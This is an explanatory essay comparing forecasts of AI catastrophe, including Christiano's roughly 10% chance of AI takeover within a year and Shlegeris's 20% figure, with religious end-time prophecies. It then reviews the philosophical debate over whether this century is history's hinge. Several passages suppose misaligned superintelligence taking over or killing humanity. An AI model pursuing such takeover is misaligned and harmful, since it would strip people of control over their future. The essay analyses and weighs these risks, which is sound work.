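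His 2025 book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, makes a prediction that is certain but conditional. In its central sentence, quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, they write that if anybody in the world creates a superintelligence with methods resembling today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The date depends on when somebody builds it, which Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, they separate "easy calls and hard calls". They point out that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years.

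Yudkowsky and Soares use past forecasts to show how unreliable dates are. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community estimate for the first "truly general AI" was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025. In 1903 the *New York Times* predicted that a flying machine might take a million years or more, about two months before the Wright brothers flew. They conclude that "nobody knows right now" and that humanity should react soon.

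In all of these examples, technology arrived earlier than people expected. Nuclear fusion and driverless cars, which have taken longer than many of their developers predicted, would have shown the same uncertainty. The page therefore gives readers the impression that AI will come soon, even though its stated conclusion is that the date is unknown.

Elsewhere the two have given ranges. In *The Problem*, written with MIRI colleagues, they say they would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that by October 2026 Soares thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left. If he expects the deaths to come from superintelligence, his median for its arrival must fall before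 late 2036. That view is compatible with refusing to name the year, but it is much more definite than "nobody knows".

Yudkowsky, Soares (writing as So8res) and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* to mark the book's first anniversary. Paul made a similar comparison when he told the Christians in Rome that "salvation is nearer to us now" than when they first believed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to humans merging with machines, followed *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Any event that will happen is nearer each year, whether it is two years away or two thousand, so words like "closer" and "nearer" convey urgency without indicating a date.

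### Warnings about the next twelve months

In a podcast interview released on November 16 (Patel, 2026), OpenAI board member Paul Christiano put an AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thinks the risk is well above 10% if developers go at full speed, without precautions that slow them significantly. He also sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the last two figures imply a more than 30% chance that a superintelligence built at full speed would take over, since 10% is 30% of one third.

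The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more exact than Christiano was. On a ratio scale, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3%, so someone who put the risk at 4% could truthfully have used his words. His "6-12 months" describes a period in which the risk is already severe, but it is easy to misread as a prediction that the takeover will come between the sixth month and the twelfth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him saying that people urgently need to find out whether such AI is three, six or twelve months away. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, notes that Christiano was careful to stress how uncertain the timing is.

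Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned, gave a higher figure for a broader event. In a post on X, quoted in Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), he saw a "very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year AI misalignment would "prevent you from going about life normally". That could mean being dead or enslaved, or living through collateral damage such as a major war or the release of a bioweapon. His 20% doesn't conflict with Christiano's 10%, because a war that AI misalignment helped to start could count even if humans stayed in charge throughout. Wennerberg goes on to imagine believing in a 10–50% chance of human extinction next year. Neither Shlegeris nor Hubinger had claimed this, since Shlegeris's event includes much besides extinction and Hubinger's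 period was a decade.

Much of the evidence behind these figures was days or weeks old. Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to a report by METR on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Shlegeris was responding to a forecast based on the same report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

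In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) makes explicit that turning that estimate into a date requires assuming the acceleration compounds. On that assumption, a simple extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away. Recursive self-improvement would have to continue without running short of computing power or easy discoveries. If the true speed-up is near 1.3, there is also far less acceleration to compound.

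METR's report came close to being the alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never sound. Mowshowitz complained that people were only now shortening their timelines, asking "Did you need three people from METR" to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. Many apparently did, which fits Yudkowsky's account of the smoke-filled room, where people wait for a respectable signal before they act on what they can already see. The report's effect counts against his prediction that no such signal would come, though Mowshowitz also describes many sceptics whom it did not persuade.

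Soon, warnings that time to act is running out also included a deadline. Jurkovic (2026) argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that if the leading company does not solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or aggressive slowing within six to twelve months in a substantial share of cases. The "1 year" in the title is shorter than the text's median estimate for superintelligence, which is perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes.

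As with Hubinger's forecast, a single period without the predicted event would do little to refute Christiano or Shlegeris. Repeated forecasts would be easier to test. If Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence every year for five years, and developers never slowed down, his forecasts would imply about a 13% chance that it never came in that time, since (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13. With a yearly chance of 20%, like Shlegeris's, the probability of five years without the event would be about 33%, and of ten years about 11%.

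### The warnings beside the religious announcements

Hal Lindsey, an American evangelical writer, worded his prediction of the end as cautiously as most AI forecasters word theirs. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), which sold millions of copies, he took the founding of Israel in 1948 as the start of the generation that would see the end. He wrote that a biblical generation was something like forty years and that, if his deduction was correct, "within forty years or so of 1948, all these things could take place". Despite the "if", "or so" and "could", readers came away expecting the end around 1988.

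| Announcement | Time limit | Probability | Source of the timing | Stated condition | Revision | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | None for the danger | None | The race between laboratories | None precise | None; a single text | No dated test |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | None | None | None | None | None; a single text | No dated test |
| "No Fire Alarm", 2017 | None | None | Argues that nobody can know | None | Expects ignorance to last | A signal that most experts accept well before AGI |
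| "Death with Dignity", 2022 | None | Survival close to 0% | Judgement of alignment work | None | Half withdrawn as a joke | Humanity solves alignment |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | None | Near certainty, if someone builds it | Declines to give a date | Superintelligence built with present methods | Ranges given elsewhere | People survive such a system |
| Christiano, 2026 | One year | About 10% for takeover | METR's report and AI's results in mathematics | No slowdown, for the 1/3 figure | Before the deadline, with reasons | Several quiet years at the same odds |
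| Shlegeris, 2026 | One year | "Maybe 20%" | A forecast based on METR's report | None in the words quoted | Not yet tested | Several quiet years at the same odds |
| Miller | 1843–44, then one day | Near certainty | Daniel 8:14 | None | After the first window closed | Christ does not return |
| Watch Tower Society | Autumn 1975 | None | Years since Adam | The date of Eve's creation | After the date | Blurred in advance |
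| Lindsey, 1970 | About 1988 | None; "could" | Israel's founding and the Gospels | His reading is right | Later books moved the period | An uneventful 1988, softened by "or so" |
| Camping | May 21, 2011 | Certainty | Genesis and 2 Peter | None | After the date | An ordinary day |
| Martin | December 21, 1954 | Certainty | Messages from space | None until the flood failed to come | On the night | A dry morning |

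Undated warnings most closely resemble religious claims that the end is near. Nobody can disprove them by waiting, just as nobody could disprove 2 Peter that way, since it says that to God a day is like a thousand years. Staff at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, make a similar complaint about the book by Yudkowsky and Soares in the article reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. The complaint is only partly right, because the book's central claim would be disproved if someone built a superintelligence with present methods and people survived. But nobody should want to run that experiment to settle an argument, so a reader who wants to know today whether the claim is true needs predictions about weaker systems.

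The audience also pushes for dates, as Miller's followers and the newspapers did. In a *Guardian* interview in February 2024, Yudkowsky introduced his estimate with "If you put me to a wall". He said humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than 50, and added: "Could be two years, could be 10." The headline included the five years but left out his opening qualification and the range. That range runs from early 2026 to early 2034, so he has not been proved wrong even though its earliest date has passed. Coxon's warning about the end of the decade similarly became "by 2030" in the headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

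Conditions can also excuse a failed forecast. Christiano's one-in-three chance applies "if we do not slow", which is a reasonable condition because he wants developers to slow down, but he did not define how much slowing would count. If companies delay a few projects and 2027 ends without superintelligence, his supporters could credit the delay while his critics call the forecast wrong. The Watch Tower Society similarly avoided responsibility for its 1975 prediction by citing uncertainty about when Eve was created. The "point of no return" is even harder to check. Someone could announce in 2028 that it had passed unseen the year before, much as Hiram Edson claimed that Christ had entered an inner room of heaven in 1844.

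Prophecy and AI warnings differ most in where their dates come from. Prophecy teachers in Lindsey's tradition chart the ages of history up to the final tribulation and Christ's return. They take the order and the ending from the Bible and fit current events into the gaps. Lindsey identified the Soviet Union with an invader in Ezekiel and saw the European Common Market as the start of a ten-nation empire. The Soviet Union later collapsed and the Common Market grew past ten members, but the ending stayed on the chart because it had never depended on either. A forecast based on how much AI speeds up research should change if the next measurement falls below the trend line. The AI 2027 forecasters have publicly moved their dates several times, and in their November update they wrote that they would "love to be corrected" on any mistakes.

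An AI graph still has a weakness that Lindsey's critics would recognise, because its measured points show research speed or the length of tasks that models can finish, not takeover or extinction. To predict catastrophe from the curve, a forecaster needs further arguments about what fast research leads to and whether people could control the result, and those arguments rest on much less data.

AI warnings also differ in using probabilities. Miller was nearly certain of the period he predicted and Camping was certain of the day, so each missed date refuted the claim. One year without a catastrophe cannot refute a forecast of 10%. The people who issue AI warnings also want their predictions to fail, whereas the Millerites longed for theirs to come true.

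### The claim that AI warnings repeat biblical prophecy

In *Prophetic memory* (2026), media scholar Amanda Lagerkvist, Old Testament scholar Blaženka Scheuer and philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh compare public figures in AI with the prophets of the Hebrew Bible. They argue that these figures, usually without realising it, speak and behave the way people remember prophets doing, and gain authority as a result. None of the figures explicitly claims a place in the Jewish or Christian tradition, so the memory of the prophets has to be implicit.

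The researchers studied social media posts, books, interviews and press articles. They began with people who appeared widely in the international press in 2023 and searched for material that combined AI with "apocalypse", "doomsday scenarios" or "end times". They then followed leads back about a decade and forward into 2024. They chose passages that showed the rhetoric they wanted to examine and do not claim to cover everything. Their sample can show what apocalyptic talk about AI is like, but not how common it is among people who warn about AI.

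Their most distinctive claim is that figures in AI speak of imminent events as something they see. Two Hebrew words for a prophet, *rō'eh* and *ḥōzeh*, come from verbs of seeing. Their main example is a 2022 interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They give his typical phrasing as "I think…we'll see in the coming years, there will be…". In the longer passage, which they also print, Altman guesses that "with the quality of language models we'll see in the coming years" Google's search engine will face a serious challenge. He makes that forecast with "I would guess" and uses "see" for the models that will come out, so the ellipsis makes an ordinary business prediction sound like a vision.

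Lagerkvist and colleagues concede that such phrases are common, but reply that what matters is who says them. This is more plausible, because journalists and politicians do ask Altman what is coming and take his answers seriously. But then his authority comes from his position, and the verb adds little to it. The argument is also too hard to refute. The historian Yuval Noah Harari denies being a prophet, and the three scholars point out that Amos denied it too. If people resemble prophets whether they accept or reject the title, the resemblance can't distinguish prophets from anyone else.

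Lagerkvist and colleagues compare a passage from Harari's book *Nexus* with Jeremiah 4. Harari warns that "if we mishandle it" AI might extinguish the light of consciousness, and Jeremiah looks at the heavens and "they had no light". Both passages use the image of darkness, but their grammar differs. Jeremiah repeats "I looked" and describes the ruin as though it were already in front of him, while Harari writes "if" and "might". The scholars' best pair of texts therefore differs on the feature they emphasise.

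The biblical story of Jonah is a better parallel for a warning that people can still act on. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people of the city repent, and God spares it. Jonah gave a date and stated no condition, but in the story his announcement works as a warning. Lagerkvist and colleagues similarly write that the presence of a prophet was a reason for hope, because it meant that disaster might still be averted. In this respect, the conditional AI warnings are closer to Jonah's than to those of Miller, who thought nothing could change the date.

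*Prophetic memory* distinguishes promises from warnings and notes that Kurzweil's promises came before the recent warnings. But it then explains them together, describing a "productive ambivalence" in which doom and salvation jointly make the technology seem powerful and attract investment. This fits Altman, who promised in 2022 that AI could help cure all human diseases, signed the extinction statement in 2023 and went on building the systems. It fits Yudkowsky badly, because the article presents the AI prophets as messengers of an industry, and he wants governments to stop that industry from building superintelligence. A promise and a warning also need different tests. Altman's promise will have failed if the cures never arrive, whereas the absence of a catastrophe could mean that governments banned superintelligence, as Yudkowsky asked.

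One of the more definite forecasts in the article is a promise rather than a warning. In 2016, Altman said that hardware capable of replicating his brain would exist in about thirteen years, which would be around 2029. Judging AI warners by the dates in this collection would therefore partly mean judging people who were selling AI.

Likeness of form can bear on truth only if true and false warnings tend to take different forms. In the odds version of Bayes' rule:

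odds that the warning is true, given its form = prior odds × P(form | true) / P(form | false)

A hurricane forecaster and a man with a false revelation about a flood both announce an imminent disaster, tell people how to survive and divide them into those who listen and those who don't. Where the two speak alike, the form of a warning is almost no evidence of whether it is true. The forecaster deserves more trust because of a record of forecasting past storms and a method that other people can check. Some features of wording do affect how much trust a speaker deserves, such as saying beforehand what would count as a mistake, but a person can do that in biblical language or in a spreadsheet.

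Lagerkvist and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the warnings are false. They close with the biblical tests for a false prophet, who speaks for the wrong god, speaks without a commission or makes predictions that fail. They think AI figures already have the authority that the first two tests concern, so only the third is unresolved. People could apply that test to an extinction warning only if the warning were wrong, because no one would survive a correct one.

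### Stuart Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, denies that the case for concern depends on the end being near. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe made this point in 2016 in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT Technology Review article replying to Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni had surveyed leading researchers and found that most put superintelligence more than 25 years away. The article quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) Etzioni had criticized. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was close, or that anyone could predict its date with precision.

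In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell imagines an alien civilisation emailing humanity. "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years," the aliens write, according to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, and an automatic reply informs them that humanity is out of the office. An article adapted from the book by Russell, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, has a second example. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. The right time to begin depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives:

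latest safe start = arrival − time needed to prepare

If superintelligence arrives in 2060 and a reliable method of alignment takes 30 years to develop, the work must start by 2030.

The reply succeeds against Etzioni, because a median of more than 25 years is no reason to ignore a danger that takes decades to prepare for. But the argument still depends on timing. It replaces the claim that AI will arrive soon with the claim that preparation must start soon, which requires an estimate of how long preparation takes. Engineers can use an asteroid's mass and orbit to make that estimate, but nobody knows how long alignment will take, or whether more time would be enough. Someone who thinks researchers could solve alignment in five years, and who expects superintelligence in 2060, can accept all of Russell's reasoning and still see no emergency in 2026.

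The undated warnings mostly keep to Russell's position. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement does so completely, and the main argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be just as strong if the machine were built in 2090. This was an advantage in late 2025, when progress seemed slower and *MIT Technology Review* ran a set of articles on correcting AI hype. Anyone whose concern rested on Russell's argument had no reason to give it up because of the apparent slowdown. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews done for that set, in which Hinton, Bengio, Russell and others explain why they were still worried, and opens by calling it a "weird time to be an AI doomer".

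Soares's interview and the warnings of November 2026 rely on the danger being near, which is not a fault in itself. Bostrom's disclaimer was about a book written in 2014, and a researcher who now believes there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year would mislead people by not saying so. The problem arises when speakers do not make clear which of their advice depends on the date.

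Christiano's case depends partly on when superintelligence arrives. According to Constantin, he wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms because intruders could steal the results, and he thinks fixing security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. By Russell's formula, if the repair takes twelve months and superintelligence could arrive in twelve months, there is no time to wait. If superintelligence is fifteen years away, the weak security is still worth fixing, but the argument for stopping algorithmic work today is much weaker. Jurkovic's advice depends on the date even more. He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are pursuing plans that are unlikely to pay off within six to twelve months, and should probably switch to lobbying for a pause. If he is wrong by ten years, some of the slower work they gave up may have been what was needed.

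## The argument that this century is the decisive one

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He argued that the discoveries of the previous two centuries had changed the world faster than ever before, and that people would soon have even greater powers. If they acted wisely over the next few centuries, he thought, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period and could then spread through the galaxy. He had made a similar remark in 1984. In a 2015 talk, he said that there are probably no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, so this may be the most critical period in the universe's history.

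MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes all three remarks and points out that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it. None of the remarks mentions AI. Parfit's period is also much longer than the periods in AI warnings, so a decisive event in 2300 would fit his words.

### From economic growth to a decisive century

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, narrowed Parfit's few centuries to one. *The most important century* (Karnofsky, 2021) is the roadmap to a series of blog posts that starts from two observations, that humanity will probably be able to spread through the galaxy eventually and that no other form of life seems to have done so yet. These observations make the present era remarkable on a scale of billions of years, but they were just as true in 1500 and may still be true in 2500. In the rest of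 the series, Karnofsky tries to show that humanity could gain this ability this century.

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues that the present rate of economic growth cannot last. He assumes growth of 2% a year, which doubles the economy about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, or roughly 234 doublings, the economy would have grown by a factor of

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

The galaxy contains at most about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in 8,200 years without going faster than light. Every atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's.

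Some readers objected that people could keep creating more value without using more material, and Karnofsky answered them in a follow-up post. Even a critical reply, *This can go on pt 1*, agrees that 2% growth for 8,200 years is not feasible and explores slower growth instead. At 0.2% a year, the economy would take about 81,000 years to reach the same size.

By this calculation, growth could continue at today's rate for about 82 more centuries, so Karnofsky concludes that this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* he reports that a common reaction is "Call me in a few thousand years I guess". This is reasonable, because a limit 8,200 years away doesn't make 2050 more important than 4050. But the arithmetic does show that today's growth is a brief phase, which could end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion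 in growth.

Karnofsky thinks an explosion is a serious possibility because growth has sped up over the long run. The economist David Roodman fitted a curve to thousands of years of economic output, and the curve, extended forward, reaches infinity this century. Karnofsky takes this to mean growth would become as fast as physical limits allow, though he notes that researchers dispute whether Roodman chose the right kind of curve. The economy would reach the atomic limit within about 250 years if it doubled every year, or about 20 years if it doubled every month.

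Growth that fast would need far more researchers than the human population can supply. Karnofsky argues that AI could fill the gap by automating scientific and technological work, because people can copy software much faster than they can raise and train scientists. In 2021 he put the chance of such AI at about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. METR's report on Anthropic now provides some direct evidence for this step in the argument.

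The last step in the argument is that the outcome could be permanent. Karnofsky thinks that whoever or whatever holds power after the explosion, whether digital copies of people or misaligned AI, could build a stable civilisation with fixed values that fills the galaxy for billions of years. The conclusion depends on this step because, without it, automated research could be one of several upheavals on the scale of the industrial revolution, and a later one might matter more.

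In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. If AI that can automate research arrives this century, he gives at least a 50% chance that this is the most important century for humans, because it is their best opportunity to influence what comes after them. He gives at least a 25% chance that it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. He puts the chance of such AI arriving this century at two-thirds, so the overall probabilities are at least one in three and one in six. These are high for such a claim, but lower than a reader would expect from the phrase alone.

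He also says he chose the phrase largely as a wake-up call. If something even more remarkable happened five billion years from now, he would still consider the series right in an important sense. This makes the superlative hard to dispute. One critic complains in *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's "most important century"* that sceptics must meet a higher standard of clarity than the arguments they criticise.

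The roadmap calls this century "our last chance to shape how that transition happens", yet the series ends without asking readers to do anything dramatic. In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky says he feels "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance" and does not know which actions would help and which would do harm. He advises people to take the few steps that seem good on almost any view, learn about AI, and put themselves in a position to act later. That advice fits a chance that may stay open for decades, but it would make little sense to someone who accepted Jurkovic's deadline of six to twelve months.

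### MacAskill's case against

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, agrees with Parfit and Karnofsky that most of what matters may lie in the far future, but he doubts that people alive now have an exceptional ability to affect it. He defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing them. Under this definition, the hinge claim means that people today are among the most influential, perhaps the top million, of the astronomical number who will ever live.

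MacAskill's definition of influence bears on whether to spend money now or invest it for later. Money invested at 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a person who cares about the far future needs a good reason to spend it today, such as the present being unusually influential. The definition also takes knowledge into account, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole course of humanity but had no way of knowing it lived at a pivotal time without being influential.

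MacAskill's main argument concerns the prior, which is the probability the claim should get before anyone looks at evidence about the present. He treats a person living now as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Someone who knows only that a person lives in Britain should put the chance that they are among its 1,000 strongest people at 1,000 in 66 million. In the same way, if a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a person living now is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the chance of dealing a royal flush three times in a row. If only a hundred trillion are to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

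If humanity will last for 10,000 centuries and one of them is the most influential, the prior odds that it is this one are 1 to 9,999. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if this century is the most influential than if it isn't. This factor must be about 10,000 to raise the probability to 50%, and about 1,100 to raise it to 10%. MacAskill says that a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. A factor of 100 would raise this century's probability from 0.01% to about 1%.

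MacAskill adds that the claim is "fishy" as well as unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but a jumbled order gives no reason to doubt the shuffle, while a pack with every suit in perfect order suggests that nobody shuffled it. An argument that one lives at the most important time in history should raise similar suspicion, because people notice the events around them more than distant ones. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to unify China, saying, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages."

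An earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), quantifies this suspicion. MacAskill lists times that must have seemed like the hinge to the people living in them, including the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the world wars. If only one century in a hundred gives this impression falsely, the impression raises the odds that the present is the hinge by at most a factor of 100. His final estimate of the probability that it is was between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the range "very made-up and very unstable".

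The limit of 100 applies to a general impression of living in important times. More specific evidence could be stronger, because fewer other centuries would produce it. When MacAskill wrote, he could fairly describe the case as informal arguments without data. METR now has measurements of machines speeding up the research that produces better machines, which nobody had during the Reformation. But these measurements concern the speed of research. They are much weaker evidence that its results will permanently settle the future, which is what makes a century the hinge.

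### The choice of prior

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, replied under MacAskill's post that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. He thinks the prior should give more weight to early centuries, because extinction or a permanent lock-in of values can happen only once, so if it happens early, it can't happen in a later century.

Ord uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that an event of unknown frequency that has not occurred in *n* periods has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of occurring in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to count lives rather than years, because more people means more chances for something to happen. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%. He favours a variant of the rule that halves both figures.

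MacAskill answered that the rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. Under it, the first human should have been 50% confident of being the strongest person who would ever live, even if billions were to follow. In a world of three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to only three-quarters, though one of them must be. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. That reply works for extinction or lock-in, which might never happen, so the missing quarter is the chance that they don't. But it doesn't work for MacAskill's question, since some century must be the most influential even if nothing is ever locked in.

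MacAskill's other objection is harder to answer. The rule doesn't specify when to start counting centuries, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Counting from the start of farming instead of the origin of the species gives about 1%, and counting from the industrial revolution gives over 20%.

The table shows how far the choice matters when the evidence is fixed at 100 to 1.

| Prior | Evidence needed for even odds | Probability after evidence of 100 to 1 |
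|---|---|---|
| 5% (Ord, counting lives) | 19 to 1 | 84% |
| 1 in 82 (the hinge falls in a fast-growing century) | 81 to 1 | 55% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 to 1 | 1% |
| 1 in a million (MacAskill's lower figure in 2019) | 999,999 to 1 | 0.01% |

The second row assumes that the decisive century must be one of Karnofsky's fast-growing ones. MacAskill accepts part of this. He calls rapid growth the strongest argument for the hinge hypothesis, because a society that invents things quickly is more likely to make the invention that decides its future. He also agrees that a civilisation on one planet is unusually easy for a few people to influence. He thinks the peak of human influence could easily fall in the next few millennia but sees no strong reason to single out this century, which puts him closer to Parfit than to Karnofsky.

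The argument that early centuries are special also makes it more likely that the most influential time is in the past. Another commenter under MacAskill's post began with a 20% chance that the most influential moment had already happened. Because earlier people can affect everyone who comes later, the commenter raised this to over 50% and gave the next ten centuries together only 2%.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects to the claim that MacAskill tests. MacAskill's version includes a vast future population, so if it were known to be true, humanity's survival would be certain. But Parfit called the period a hinge because survival was in doubt. Mogensen suggests saying instead that the *expected* future population is vast, which is compatible with a serious risk of dying out soon.

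That change greatly raises the prior. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is humanity's last and a 90% chance that 10,000 centuries remain, including this one. The expected number is about 9,000, and it is tempting to conclude that the prior for this century is 1 in 9,000. The correct method works out the chance in each case and then averages:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,000 ≈ 10%

Using MacAskill's figures for the number of people, Mogensen finds that a 10% chance that ours is the last generation raises the prior probability that this century is the decisive one by at least thirteen orders of magnitude.

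Mogensen is right about the mathematics, and MacAskill's tiny numbers do not apply to Parfit's claim. But almost all of the 10% comes from the case in which this century is the last one, where it is the most influential remaining century only because no others follow. If nobody could have prevented the extinction, the century was not influential in any useful sense. The high prior therefore doesn't show that people now have more power over a long future than their descendants will have.

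MacAskill also uses history to argue that later people will have more influence. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, accepted slavery and knew nothing of most threats to human survival, so that person would have done better to leave money to people today than to try to improve the far future directly. Knowledge is still growing, and people in 2400 may see our time the same way.

Mogensen replies that the trend concerns only what people can achieve by spending. If the good they can achieve by investing has risen just as fast, the trend gives no reason to prefer investing now. He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear, since MacAskill counts efforts to win more people over to altruism as investment but seems to count other lasting changes in values as spending. MacAskill's advice to wait also assumes that later humans will still be able to use what they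 inherit, which would be false if superintelligence came soon and brought a point of no return this century.

### Ord's time of perils and Thorstad's objection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that the present is decisive because it is dangerous. He says humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". Nuclear weapons made human action a greater threat to survival than nature, and newer technologies have added to the threat. If people learn to control these technologies, the risk will fall and a very long future will become likely. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, at one in six by 2100.

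A high risk seems to make preventing extinction more valuable. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that this is true only if the risk later falls. His simplest model gives every century that humanity survives the same value, *v*, and the same extinction risk, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, the future is worth four centuries. Removing only this century's risk would guarantee humanity this century and leave the same four-century prospect after it, so the total would rise to five, a gain of one. With a constant risk of 1%, the future is worth 99 centuries, and removing this century's risk raises that to 100, which is also a gain of one century.

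One century is still worth a great deal, since it includes the lives of everyone alive today. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing the risk is astronomically more important than, for example, fighting poverty. In his model, cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its size is worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

Making later centuries more valuable raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century. If it grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century. Even cutting the risk by 90% in every century to come would be worth only 45 centuries in the simple model, because the remaining 2% risk per century still ends most futures fairly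 soon.

The gain becomes very large when the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. The following figures come from Thorstad's formula for a time of perils, with a 20% risk during the dangerous period. They show the value, in centuries, of removing all of this century's risk.

| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
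|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 20 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 269 | 1 |

If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, so surviving this century achieves little. Someone who thinks humanity will always be in great danger therefore has less reason to call this century decisive than someone who expects safety to follow.

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. Any constant risk as high as 1% per century makes such survival practically impossible, so Beckstead's view implies that the lower rows should not be given a very low probability. Even a small probability greatly raises the value of removing this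 century's risk. A person who is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century, but gives a 1% chance to one dangerous century followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, should value removing this century's risk at about 21 centuries.

This answer weakens Thorstad's conclusion, but it relies heavily on an unlikely case. A person could give that case almost no probability and still make the gain as large as they liked by assuming even lower later risks. Someone who gives this answer needs a positive reason to think that the risk will fall.

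### Whether AI could make the future safe

One reason Parfit gave in his 2015 talk is that once people have spread to other planets, no single disaster on Earth can kill everyone. MacAskill replies that settling other planets helps mainly against asteroids, which are a very small part of the danger. Ord attributes almost two-thirds of his one-in-six estimate to misaligned superintelligence, and an AI able to kill everyone on one planet would not find it much harder to do so on two. Thorstad considers three arguments for a future fall in risk and finds them unconvincing, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his work, but in an abstract of the online version he limits this verdict to arguments that do not appeal to AI.

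McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument that this century is decisive, using Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up the longer humanity is exposed to it. A step risk comes from a single transition, and McAleese's main example is the creation of the first superintelligence. Humanity may not survive into later centuries if that transition goes badly. Once it has gone well, the danger from it is over, and an aligned superintelligence might be powerful enough to prevent other catastrophes too.

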